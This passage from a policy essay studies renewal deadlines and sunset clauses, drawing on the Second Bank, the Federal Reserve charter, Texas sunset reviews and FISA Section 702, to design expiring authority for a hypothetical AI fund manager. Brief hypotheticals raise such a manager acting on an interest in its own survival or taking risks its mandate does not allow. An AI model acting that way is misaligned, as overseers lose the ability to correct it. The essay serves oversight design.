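A rough calculation partly supports Hammond. Campbell puts the federal deposits at $10 million before the removal, and $2 million remained in March, so the Bank had lost about $8 million. While cutting loans, it also added $2.8 million to its gold and silver, a sensible precaution against a run. The lost deposits and added reserves come to $10.8 million, about four-fifths of the fall in lending. A cautious banker with no political aims might have done most of what Biddle did.

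Caution is a weaker explanation for how the contraction ended. Merchants and even the Bank's own allies turned against Biddle, and in the summer of 1834 Congress adjourned without passing a charter. The Bank then resumed normal lending, although it had not regained the deposits. The inflow of gold and silver may have made this safer than it would have been in January, but the timing followed the politics closely. Biddle probably restricted credit for longer than safety required, mainly to recover the deposits but also in the hope of renewing the charter.

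Biddle's attempt failed, and it showed the public the power that Jackson had warned about. Between December 1833 and June 1834, Congress received more than 700 petitions about the deposits, and 70 per cent of them supported returning the money to the Bank. When petitioners came to Jackson, he sent them to Biddle, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *National Banks*. The Senate censured Jackson in March, but in April the House voted against both a new charter and the return of the deposits.

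Any manager whose authority is about to expire has legitimate reasons to do things that also hurt those who refuse to renew it. The hypothetical fund's AI manager might have to sell holdings before its term ends because its successor could not manage them, and the sales would alarm voters whether or not the AI had any interest in its own survival. The law could reduce suspicion by setting a winding-down schedule at the start of each term, so that people could check the sales against it.

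The Second Bank's federal charter expired in March 1836. The Bank continued under a Pennsylvania charter and failed in 1841. A financial panic struck the country in May 1837, and historians disagree about how much the lapse contributed. Todd cites estimates that the money supply grew by about 30 per cent a year from 1834 to 1836, compared with 2.7 per cent a year in the previous three years. Hammond blames Jackson for freeing the state banks from restraint and giving them public money to lend. Esbitt attributes the panic mainly to pressure from British credit markets and says American policy made it worse. The harm from refusing renewal is therefore less clear here than during the War of 1812.

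### Permanence for the Federal Reserve

The United States had no central bank for more than 75 years. After a severe banking panic in 1907, Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, with twelve regional Reserve Banks and a supervisory board in Washington. The Reserve Banks opened in November 1914, and their charters were due to expire twenty years later.

The McFadden Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on 25 February 1927, gave the Reserve Banks permanent charters before their original twenty-year charters expired. Richardson, Park and colleagues explain the timing in *McFadden Act of 1927*. By the mid-1920s, politicians and bankers agreed that the system had succeeded, because growth had been fast, recessions short and financial crises contained. But they also knew that its two predecessors had lost their charters, which created uncertainty about whether the Federal Reserve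 would keep its own.

Most of the act dealt with other matters. It let national banks open branches where state law allowed state banks to, and it loosened lending rules for Federal Reserve member banks. The branches caused the controversy. Opponents complained that big-city banks would gain at the expense of local communities. The charters seem to have passed as a less disputed part of this larger bill, which made it a poor occasion to examine a central bank closely.

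Good performance, or at least a good reputation, clearly helped the Federal Reserve, and so did the year chosen for the charter debate. Richardson and colleagues write that a debate on the original schedule would have fallen during the Great Depression, and that the Federal Reserve as it now exists might not have survived it.

The case for acting early rests on what happened in 1811 and 1832. Congress and the president had ended two banks that many people thought were working well, and the first closure left the government without its main lender just before a war. If the Federal Reserve's charter had still needed renewal in 1934, anyone able to block it could have demanded concessions by threatening to close the central bank in a depression.

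However, Congress cancelled the Federal Reserve's only scheduled charter renewal in 1927, two years before the crash. Marriner Eccles, who became its chairman in 1934, told reporters that its structure had "been put to a severe test and has not stood that test". He said the structure had aggravated and prolonged the worst phases of the Depression. Eccles was campaigning for more central control at the time, but this was still a remarkable criticism for a chairman to make of his own institution. By acting early, Congress judged the Federal Reserve on its best years and took the decision away from a later Congress that had seen how it performed in the Depression.

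Permanent charters did not prevent reform. The Banking Act of 1933 created a committee to oversee the buying and selling of government bonds, and a second act in 1935 moved control from the regional banks to the board in Washington. Todd records that the House passed the 1935 bill by 271 votes to 110. Both acts addressed faults that the Depression had exposed. Under the correction prediction, a renewal would lead to this kind of reform, but no charter date prompted either act.

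A renewal deadline in 1934 would also have come too late to correct the mistakes of the previous four years, though it might have made officials more careful as it approached. The votes for reform suggest that Congress would have renewed the charters on new terms, but the defeat of 1811 shows that a bank with wide support can still lose by one vote. On this evidence, the 1927 decision did more good than harm. It worked because later politicians were willing to change a permanent institution during a crisis, which nobody could have counted on.

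### The effect of the date

The date of a renewal vote can affect the result more than the manager's record does. Suppose the invented fund's AI manager beats its benchmark by half a percentage point a year for five years, which adds about 250 billion to a fund of 10,000 billion. If markets then fall by 20 per cent just before the vote, the fund loses 2,000 billion, eight times what the manager added, even though any manager holding the benchmark would have lost the same. Voters who look only at the fund's latest value would dismiss a good manager after a crash and keep a bad one during a boom.

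If a government could decide early whether to renew the AI manager's authority, as Biddle tried to get Congress to do for the Second Bank and as Congress did for the Federal Reserve in 1927, it would choose a year when markets were high. A fixed date prevents this, but the decision then depends more on how markets happen to be doing at the time.

Elections are easier to plan around than markets. If a country voted every four years and renewed the manager's authority every five, an election and a renewal would fall in the same year once every twenty years, and legislators could move those renewals by a year well in advance. That would not work where a government can fall at any time and force an early election.

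## Sunset reviews of government agencies in Texas and other American states

The bank charters provide about a dozen renewal decisions over more than two centuries, while American state legislatures used sunset laws to review nearly 1,500 agencies between 1976 and 1981. Many of these agencies were licensing boards, which decide who may practise a trade or profession, and few resembled a national fund. But the reviews are numerous enough to show what tends to happen when renewal becomes routine.

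### How the idea spread and why some states gave it up

Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976. That year John Gardner, the founding chairman of the citizens' group Common Cause, gave a US Senate subcommittee ten principles for a workable sunset law. He wanted agencies to expire about every six or eight years, competent staff to study each one before legislators voted, and safeguards against arbitrary closure. In *The Status of Sunset in the States*, a survey for Common Cause, Stephens (1982) counted 35 states with sunset laws. Ten of the laws covered only regulatory agencies, ten covered every agency the legislature had created, and the other fifteen fell in between.

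Some legislatures scheduled more agencies for review than they could examine. Alabama's House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours in 1977, and did the same the next year. Arkansas considered 136 agencies in 1979, and complaints about the time this took helped bring its law close to repeal. Legislators had also hoped for smaller budgets, but most states began with regulatory boards, some of which were funded entirely by licence fees, so closing them saved the state little.

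North Carolina's sunset commission was due to review the boards that oversee lawyers and doctors in 1981, and both professions disliked its recommendations. Under heavy lobbying, the legislature took away the commission's staff and repealed automatic termination, though it still told its committees to review certain boards. South Dakota suspended its sunset law in 1979, Mississippi ended its own in 1984 and South Carolina followed in 1998, according to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*.

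Early success may also have made the laws seem less necessary. When Mississippi scheduled sixteen agencies for review in 1980, only one was still functioning. Dormant agencies can be abolished only once, and Baugus and Bose (2015) suggest in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, a study for the Mercatus Center, that some states may have cut back or dropped sunset because later reviews had less to find. Florida, which Common Cause had held up as a success, abolished its process in 2011.

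### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977, second after Colorado. Its schedule now covers 134 agencies and other public bodies, and it reviews an average of 22 every two years, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). The legislature holds a regular session only every other year, so most of the review work happens between sessions.

A review cycle begins in September of an odd-numbered year, when the commission posts each agency's self-evaluation. In it, the agency describes its work, supplies performance data and names the problems it thinks the review should consider. The commission's staff of about 30 then investigate for three to eight months. They interview employees, make comparisons with other states and take comments from the public. They don't share those comments with the agency, so a dentist can complain about the dental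 board without the board finding out.

The legislature has given the staff sixteen questions to ask in every review, including whether the agency duplicates another's work and how well it handles complaints. One question now covers whether the agency uses AI, how it oversees that use, and how AI affects the agency's ability to meet its goals.

The commission has twelve members. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the state Senate, appoints five senators and one member of the public, and the speaker of the House appoints five representatives and another member of the public. After the staff publish their report, the commissioners hold a public hearing, where the agency responds to the report and anyone may testify. At a later meeting, the commissioners vote on each recommendation, including whether the agency should continue.

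The sunset commission can order some management changes itself, but changes to the law require a bill. Legislators may remove the commission's recommendations from that bill or add their own, and the governor may veto it. If no bill becomes law, an agency with an expiry date begins a one-year wind-down instead of receiving the usual twelve-year renewal.

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission reports in *Impact of Sunset Reviews* that it has conducted 603 reviews since 1977. Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and transferred or merged the work of another 54. Roughly five reviews in six therefore left the agency in place, although the totals mix agencies with programmes and many agencies have had several reviews. About ten years ago, the commission reported 37 abolished and 42 transferred or merged. Since then, outright closures have slowed from about one a year to one every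 two years, while transfers and mergers have continued at about the same pace.

The legislature has adopted 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations since 2001. The rate varies by session. The commission reported 95 per cent for its statutory and funding proposals in 2023, and the rate for statutory proposals alone was 78 per cent in 2025.

The commission also credits its reviews with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on the commission. These figures are forecasts, and a single forecast can account for most of a session's total. The reported net gain of $135 million from the 2025 session depends on an estimate that moving prisoners into rehabilitation programmes sooner will save more than $147 million over five years.

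### The review of the Texas Lottery Commission

The Texas Lottery Commission, which ran the state lottery, went through the whole process between 2023 and 2025. In its self-evaluation of September 2023, the commission raised one major issue, the courier companies that buy tickets for customers who order online. The law did not mention couriers, but they accounted for an estimated 9 per cent of draw-game sales.

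In May 2024 the Sunset review staff reported that the Texas Lottery Commission's governing board was too passive. They still recommended continuing the agency for another twelve years, and they treated the question of banning lottery couriers as outside their remit. At the August hearing, the board's chair and the agency's new executive director struggled to answer questions. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Lottery Commission Sunset Staff Report with Commission Decisions* (2024) records that in September the Sunset commissioners accepted the twelve years but asked for a follow-up review after four. They also sent the staff back to examine the couriers and the agency's leadership.

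In the second investigation, the Sunset staff read thousands of additional pages of internal documents and found much more. They published their findings in the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Lottery Commission Staff Evaluation* (2025). In 2016 the lottery agency's lawyers had listed possible legal problems with couriers, yet Gary Grief, then the executive director, had employees tell one courier that it needed no licence. In 2022 he told a House committee that the agency had no business relationship with couriers. The Sunset staff called this misleading at best, because in 2020 he had signed letters that appeared to let three couriers take card payments on the lottery's behalf. Grief had retired midway through the review and did not respond to the Sunset staff's request for an interview.

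Ticket sales set a record every year that Grief ran the agency, and the staff could not rule out that wanting higher sales had influenced his decisions. An AI manager with excellent returns could likewise be taking risks that its mandate does not clearly allow, and a reviewer who looked only at the returns would miss them.

The agency began to reform before the legislature voted. Its board set up subcommittees, proposed rules against internet sales and, in December 2024, required the director to bring significant policy questions to the board, but the bill to continue the agency still failed. Senator Bob Hall then introduced another bill, with the Senate's permission, almost two months after the filing deadline. He argued that the agency was "beyond reform", according to the case for the bill published by the Texas Legislature.

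Hall's bill abolished the agency, banned couriers and gave the lottery to the state's licensing department from September 2025, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Lottery Commission to be disbanded as state game gets new restrictions* (2025). It also included many of the Sunset Commission's recommendations. The lottery now expires in September 2029 unless legislators renew it, though some had tried to end it at once. Hall said in an interview reposted by Public Gaming that the state could not balance its budget without the roughly $3 billion the lottery brought in. Legislators could therefore carry out a threat to abolish the agency, but not a threat to end the lottery. They could likewise replace the invented fund's manager much more easily than they could close the fund, which pays every household a dividend.

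This result largely fits the correction prediction, because the new terms dealt with faults the review had found. But the correction was slow. The first courier approached the agency in late 2015, two years after the legislature had last renewed it, and almost eight more years passed before the next review began.

### What the early surveys found

Common Cause sent a questionnaire to the officials who ran sunset reviews, and all 35 states replied. About two-thirds named greater efficiency and accountability as a main benefit. A third had seen agencies "cleaning shop" before a review. The states had closed almost one in five of the agencies reviewed since 1976 and changed about one in three.

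These answers came from people judging their own work, in a survey by a group that had campaigned for the laws. Some of the closed agencies had already stopped functioning. The closure rate also fell, from 25 per cent in 1977 to 17 per cent in 1981, though the first figure covers only 44 agencies with known outcomes. Still, the survey is hard to reconcile with the later conclusion in *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* that legislatures rubber-stamped most sunset legislation, because even in 1981 they changed or closed more than half of the agencies whose outcomes were known.

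In 70 per cent of the states, the average sunset hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and officials in a third of the states heard only from the licensed professions. Pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators rejected the reviewers' advice. In Texas, Common Cause compared campaign contributions with the adoption rates of recommendations made in 1979. The two lowest adoption rates coincided with the two largest sets of contributions, which came from the state bar and the estate agents' association. Two cases cannot establish that the money caused the result, but they suggest that a known renewal date helps organised interests prepare at least as much as it helps the public.

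### Sunset as a bargaining tool

Baugus and Bose studied 505 more recent reviews in eleven states. Legislatures ended the board or law in 104 of them, or 21 per cent. Ohio, which reviews many small and temporary committees, accounted for 79 of the 104. The rate in the other ten states was about 11 per cent.

Baugus and Bose had expected to find legislators using the threat of closure to extract donations and other favours from the professions. As a rough test, they checked whether the committees in charge were more partisan than the legislature or included its leaders, since either might make favours easier to collect. Of the 25 states with information, five met the first condition and four the second, but only one met both. Baugus and Bose concluded that such extraction happens but does not explain why sunset laws exist. The test is weak, because an evenly balanced committee can also collect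 donations, and they did not examine the donations themselves.

A different explanation is that expiry dates help the legislature bargain with the governor. A legislature creates an agency, but the governor then runs it, and the agency drifts towards the governor's preferences. Most state legislators work part-time and know less about the agency than its staff do. They could threaten its budget, but the agency often sits inside a large department whose budget they do not want to cut. An expiry date lets them threaten that agency alone. Anyone who wants to keep the agency then needs the legislators' votes and has to consider what they want.

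Closing an agency occasionally is enough to keep the threat credible. Texas legislators, for instance, wanted the state's dental board to reach a compromise with another board, and they let the dental board lapse when it failed to do so. On this account, a legislature may value sunset reviews even if they close few agencies and save no money. Jonathan Waller's 2009 doctoral thesis, which Baugus and Bose cite, found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

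This theory overlaps with both the correction and the bargaining predictions. Legislators who use a renewal to demand better supervision of dentists are correcting the agency as well as bargaining. Baugus and Bose did not measure whether agencies' policies moved towards what legislators wanted, or whether the demands were related to the agencies' work.

### The 2017 dispute over the Texas Medical Board

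Five Texas agencies were due to expire on 1 September 2017, including the medical board, which licenses the state's doctors. Together they regulated more than 200,000 jobs, according to Community Impact (2017). A "safety net" bill would have kept them open, but the Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative House members, blocked the House version shortly before a deadline. The agencies' survival then depended on the Senate, where Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick controlled what came to a vote.

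The Texas Tribune (2017) reported that Patrick threatened on 17 May to push for a special session unless two other bills passed. One would have required voter approval for more local tax increases. The other, known as the bathroom bill, would have restricted which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The House did not meet his demands, and he let the safety-net bill die. Each chamber blamed the other. The regular session ended on 29 May, and Governor Greg Abbott had to call legislators back in July. He added 20 priorities to the agenda, including both issues Patrick had pushed.

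The Texas Medical Association's *Medical Board Renewed; Special Session Ends* explains that, without renewal, the board would have had a year to wind down starting on 1 September, but the Medical Practice Act, the law governing the practice of medicine in Texas, would have expired that same day. A designer could make the same mistake with the hypothetical fund by letting the mandate expire along with the AI manager's authority, which would leave the people who took over the portfolio without instructions.

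The House approved the renewals unanimously on 11 August, and Abbott signed them within hours. Patrick had won a second chance for his bills and an extra month of debate, but the Associated Press (2017) reported that most of Abbott's 20 other items failed, including the bathroom bill.

The bill was worth holding back because, as the unanimous vote showed, no member of the House wanted to close the medical board, so every member had something to lose from delay. This is the kind of leverage that the bargaining prediction says a blocker will have. But the leverage was limited, because the House did not give in to Patrick's threat and the governor provided another way to keep the board open.

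The legislature still made routine corrections to other agencies. Earlier that year it had passed 17 other sunset bills containing 80 per cent of the commission's proposed changes to the law, according to the Texas Comptroller. Most agencies are too small or obscure for legislators to gain leverage by threatening to block their renewal. A national fund would be neither, so its renewal would probably resemble the medical board's more than the typical agency's.

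### The estimated effect on state economies

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt made a much larger claim for sunset laws in *An Iridescent Sunset* (2025), published in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*. They used yearly data on American states from 1963 to 2022 and separated laws that make agencies expire from laws that make regulations expire. Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in states that adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had not. If output per person rose by $12,000 in the adopting states and by $3,000 in the others, the estimated effect would be $9,000. The method assumes that without the law, output per person would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

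In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt estimates that within ten years of a state adopting sunset reviews, its real GDP per person was on average about 27 per cent, or $9,000, higher than it would otherwise have been. The gains usually tapered off after about five years. Jones and Quandt's explanation is that states cleared out low-value agencies once and had little left to gain afterwards.

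Leaving out states that lack a good match makes the estimate "meaningfully smaller." Quandt takes this to mean that a subset of states drives the largest results, and some groups of adopters show small or even negative effects. Among states with laws that make regulations expire, Tennessee had the clearest gain, roughly $3,000 a person. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* explains that this gain is relative to a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states built to resemble Tennessee before it adopted its law in 1991. Results for New Hampshire and Utah were inconclusive.

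An effect of 27 per cent is very hard to believe. Spread over ten years, it means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. American output per person has typically grown by about 2 per cent a year, so reviewing some licensing boards would have more than doubled a state's growth rate. If most of the gain came in the first five years, the extra growth in those years would be nearly 5 points a year.

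The proposed mechanism is also too small to explain the estimated gain. The savings claimed by the Texas commission over four decades total about $35 per current resident, while the estimated gain is $9,000 per person every year. The savings exclude benefits to businesses and consumers, but these would have to be enormous to close the gap. The fifteen agencies that Mississippi closed were already defunct, so closing them can have freed very few resources.

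More likely, the adopting states were growing faster for other reasons. By 1982, 35 states had passed sunset laws, so few remained for comparison, and their economies may have been quite different. Texas and Colorado, the first two adopters, both produced oil and gas. The energy boom of the late 1970s helped the economies of such states and faded in the early 1980s, which could produce the same pattern of quick gains that taper after five years. The study is some evidence that early reviews do more than later ones, but its headline number should have almost no influence on a decision about a fund.

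### Separating the review from the expiry date

State sunset laws combine an investigation of an agency with its automatic closure if legislators do nothing. Either could cause the reforms that follow, and researchers cannot tell which by comparing states with and without sunset laws.

The review seems to have been the main cause of the outcome in the lottery case. Investigators found the letters to the payment companies, and the agency began to change after a bad hearing. The legislature could have passed the law abolishing the agency in any session, but the expiry date forced legislators to deal with it in 2025. The agency's board might also have reformed more slowly if it had not needed their votes.

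Some Texas bodies are reviewed but have no expiry date, which allows a rough comparison with those that have one. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) lists five bills for such bodies. Four of them, all for river authorities, passed anyway. The fifth, for the Texas Ethics Commission, failed, but the agency continues to operate and will next be reviewed in twelve years. The river bills were easy to pass because they had no effect on the state's budget. The failure of the ethics bill suggests that without a deadline, legislators can leave an agency's problems alone without immediate consequences.

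The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, would accept that drawback. It wants to keep the reviews but repeal the rule that makes the bills "must pass", because it believes special interests use the bills to expand government. The 2017 dispute offers a different reason to remove the deadline, since without it Patrick would have gained no leverage by holding back the bill.

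Better evidence could come from the commission's orders for changes that agencies can make without a new law. The commission issued 106 of these orders in the 2024-25 cycle. *The Implementation of Sunset Advisory Commission Management Actions* (Texas State Auditor's Office, 2024) describes checks on whether agencies carried out the orders they reported as complete. If the expiry date matters, agencies that face one should comply faster than protected agencies given orders of similar difficulty. They should also comply more slowly once the legislature has renewed them and the next deadline is twelve years away.

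Another test would be to compare how many recommendations legislators adopted before and after a state dropped automatic termination but kept its reviews. North Carolina would be a poor candidate because the lobbying that ended expiry there would also have blocked recommendations. A legislature could test the effect of expiry more cleanly by giving every agency the same review and choosing at random which ones also expire. Comparisons outside the states are less clean. Congress has let temporary federal laws expire without a standard review of this kind, and Norway reviews its oil fund's manager with no expiry date.

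Texas already reviews one large public investor without letting it expire, as Norway does. The Teacher Retirement System, which manages teachers' pensions, must go through sunset review, but the legislature cannot let it lapse because the state constitution created it. Reviews can still change how such funds work. One review led to closer oversight of the board that runs the state employees' pension fund and more disclosure about the fund's alternative investments, which are often the hardest holdings for outsiders to value.

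## Expiring surveillance powers in the US Congress

Surveillance powers resemble a national fund more than most state agencies do, because the government badly wants to keep them and members of Congress fear the consequences of refusing to renew them. Intelligence agencies also use these powers in secret, so legislators depend on those agencies for information. Since 2001, Congress has set end dates for several of these powers and let at least four of the dates pass without renewal.

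### The Patriot Act provisions, 2001 to 2020

Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Later renewals mainly concerned three powers. Section 215 let the FBI obtain a secret court order for business records. Roving wiretaps let it follow a suspect from phone to phone without returning to the court each time. The "lone wolf" power, which Congress added in 2004, let the FBI watch a foreigner suspected of terrorism who had no known link to a foreign group.

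| Decision | New information | What changed | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006, after two short extensions | Press report of wiretapping without warrants, December 2005 | 14 of the 16 provisions became permanent; new audits and rights to challenge orders | Deadline, with added pressure from the disclosure |
| December 2009 and February 2010 | Audits showing FBI misuse of a related power | Nothing | No change |
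| February and May 2011 | Two senators' warnings about a secret reading of the law | Nothing | No change |
| June 2015, a day after a lapse | Leak of 2013; appeals court ruling, May 2015 | End of the government's bulk collection of phone records | Disclosure, with the deadline forcing a vote |
| November 2019 | Closure of the replacement phone-records programme | Nothing; extension to March 2020 | No change |
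| March 2020 | Inspector general's report on faulty wiretap applications, December 2019 | All three powers lapsed | Disagreement over reforms at the deadline |

The first renewal is good evidence that a deadline can improve oversight. Gersen describes the debate as particularly intense, and Congress needed short extensions before it agreed on terms. Congress also ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit how the FBI demanded records. In 2007 the first audits found that the FBI had misused national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval. But when the remaining provisions came up again between 2009 and 2011, Congress extended them four times without changing them.

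The 2011 debates also did not bring out the most important fact about section 215, that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Two senators who knew, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned that the government had a secret interpretation of the law, but secrecy rules stopped them from describing it. The public learned the details in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents to the press.

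Two years later, Senate leaders wanted to extend the provisions unchanged but lacked the votes, and the provisions lapsed on 1 June 2015. The next day Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection. If section 215 had been permanent, Senate leaders could have protected it by never scheduling a vote, although an appeals court had already ruled that the section did not allow the bulk collection.

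Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* records that the House passed a renewal with new safeguards in 2020 and that the Senate vote was scheduled for 14 May. The three powers had already expired on 15 March. The Senate strengthened the safeguards, President Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the bill. The House, the Senate and the president may each have preferred some renewal to none, but they could not agree on one. The FBI could still use the powers in investigations that had begun before the deadline, and an older, narrower law on business records came back into force. This made it easier for Congress not to act, and its next large surveillance law, in 2024, did not restore the expired powers.

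### Section 702, 2007 to 2024

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the surveillance procedures for up to a year at a time, rather than issuing an order for each target. The agencies also collected messages between Americans and targets, and the FBI could search for those messages without a warrant. Most disputes over renewal have concerned these searches.

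The table starts with the law that preceded Section 702. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes most of the changes.

| Decision | New information | What changed | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007, for 180 days | Press report of secret wiretapping, 2005; court rulings in 2007 | First law allowing collection without a court order for each target | Court rulings |
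| July 2008, five months after a lapse | Further debate over the secret programme | Section 702, with yearly court approval | Lapse and earlier disclosure |
| December 2012 | Little that the public could see | Nothing | No change |
| January 2018, after a short extension | Snowden's leak; breaches the NSA acknowledged in 2017 | Rules for searches and limits on the FBI | Disclosure, with action delayed until the deadline |
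| April 2024, after a four-month extension | Improper FBI searches, made public in 2023 | Tighter search rules, but wider collection powers | Disclosure and deadline together |

Congress renewed Section 702 for five years in December 2012, six months before Snowden's leak. The leak showed how the NSA was using the section, but Congress made no significant changes to it until January 2018. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has generally amended the section when renewing it. Deadlines may force reluctant legislators to act, or legislators who know a deadline is coming may put off a correction they could make sooner. The delay after the leak suggests some of both.

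*FBI Section 702 query violations* reports that FBI staff carried out more than 278,000 searches between 2020 and early 2022 that did not meet legal standards, including searches for protesters, journalists, campaign donors and members of Congress. The 2024 renewal required a supervisor or lawyer to approve most searches for Americans, and the FBI's deputy director to approve the most politically sensitive ones.

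*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's count of its searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. But the count had dropped to about 57,000 in 2023, before the new law, which codified approval procedures that the FBI had already adopted. The FBI may have been correcting its practices before a renewal, as some state agencies did before their sunset reviews, or responding to the court that had found the violations. Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate, testified to Congress that the FBI does not track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

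The same renewal also expanded the programme by letting the government demand help from many more kinds of company and collect intelligence on the international drug trade. An amendment to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212. A renewal date opens the whole law to amendment, so people can use it to expand a manager's power as easily as to restrict it.

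### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 law set the next deadline for 20 April 2026. A few days before, both chambers passed a ten-day extension without changes, according to CyberScoop. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal that would also have banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, a subject that techyes.pages.dev's *Congress fisa section 702 45 day extension* (2026) calls entirely unrelated. The bill stalled in the Senate, and Congress extended the deadline again, to 12 June.

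A procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined Democrats in opposing it (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against another short extension, and Section 702 expired the next day.

The opponents had different reasons for voting no. Nineteen House Republicans opposed the extension, including Thomas Massie, who had long wanted a warrant requirement. Democrats were protesting against Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, as acting director of national intelligence. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the choice had turned even ardent Democratic supporters of the programme against a short extension. Their demand was partly a correction because it concerned who would control the power, but it did not address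 any fault in Section 702 itself.

Trump added his own demand on 17 June, refusing to approve a renewal unless Congress also passed an election bill with new voter identification rules. He was threatening to block a power that his own agencies wanted, whereas the bargaining prediction usually involves an opponent holding up renewal. A finance minister who depended on the invented fund's AI manager could also threaten to block its renewal if colleagues wanted it even more than the minister did.

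Before the lapse, the Speaker of the House warned that about 65 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on Section 702. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that members were in no hurry to act, partly because collection had continued.

Collection could continue because, under a transition rule, any order or directive in force when the law ends stays valid until its own expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). In March, a month before the original deadline, the surveillance court had approved the programme for another year, Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) reports. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that collection can run until 17 March 2027.

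Some members of Congress doubted that companies would keep co-operating. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, pointed out that no court had tested the arrangement for Section 702. But there was a close precedent from the 180-day law that lapsed in 2008. The surveillance court ruled after the lapse that directives issued under that law remained in force and that the court could still enforce them. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026). Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA chief lawyer, told the same programme that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid.

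Transition rules like this one protect the public from a sudden gap in surveillance and reduce the concessions that opponents of renewal can win by threatening one. But they also reduce the pressure on supporters to accept reforms. The government can strengthen its position further by obtaining fresh approval shortly before a deadline, as it also did in 2024. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected then that surveillance could continue even if Congress refused to renew the law.

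The same device would work in the invented fund. Suppose a board approves the AI manager's investment plan once a year, and each plan remains valid until its own end date, even if the manager's authority expires first. If the board approved a new plan one month before that expiry, the manager could keep operating for eleven extra months. The law should therefore start any winding-down period when the authority expires, and should not let later approvals lengthen it.

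When the last orders expire, the government will generally have to show the court probable cause for each target separately. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so it could hardly do this for most of them. The deadline that matters most is therefore March 2027. A new Congress will be in session by then, with Democrats controlling both chambers after winning them in the November 2026 elections.

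Supporters want to renew Section 702 surveillance powers before the next Congress begins. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Himes, though a Democrat, favoured acting early because the next Congress would produce "a very different 702". Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. By late November, Congress had not decided whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

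When Congress extended the Federal Reserve's charter in 1927, it took a decision away from later Congresses. In 2026, however, voters have already chosen the next Congress. A fund's designer could stop an outgoing legislature from deciding for its elected successor by barring renewal votes between an election and the new legislature's first sitting. If an outgoing majority could repeal that rule, it would be secure only in a constitution.

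### Spending after an authorization expires

Many federal programmes outlast their end dates without any transition rule. Congress usually passes two kinds of law for a programme. An authorization sets up the programme and often limits how much money Congress may give it in each of several years. An appropriation then provides the money, normally for one year. If the authorization of funding expires but Congress still passes an appropriation, the agency can generally keep spending, because the appropriation is itself a law.

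The Congressional Budget Office, which provides Congress with budget analysis, tracks appropriations for activities whose authorizations have expired. For fiscal year 2024, it counted $516 billion in such appropriations, under 491 expired authorizations. The authorization for veterans' health care expired in 1998, but Congress has continued to fund that care.

House rules allow a member to object to an appropriation that lacks an authorization, but the House routinely waives the rule. Appropriators still have some control because they decide each year how much to spend, but Congress loses the scheduled occasion to ask whether the programme works and to rewrite its purpose.

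Despite these totals, some expiry dates have practical effect. When an authorization of funding expires, the agency usually keeps its legal powers, but the end of Section 702 will remove a power once the transition period is over. A sunset clause for the invented fund should end the AI manager's authority to trade. If it only ended the approval of the manager's budget, a legislature could keep paying the supplier's yearly fee and never hold the renewal vote. The law could also state that paying the fee does not renew the authority, so that ministers could not treat a routine budget as consent.

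### Gersen's case for temporary laws and Kysar's reply

Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially useful against newly recognised risks, and uses the laws that followed the September 11 attacks as his case study. When a danger is new, legislators know little about it and may overreact to a recent shock. A temporary law makes them decide again later, when they have evidence of how it has worked and may be less afraid. It also spreads the work of making policy over time, which makes it easier to experiment and adjust.

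He also argues that temporary laws strengthen the legislature against the executive, because officials who want to keep a power must ask for it again, and that they give later majorities more control. In 1994, for example, Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 when Congress did not renew it, despite proposals to make it permanent. If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have needed both chambers and the president to repeal it.

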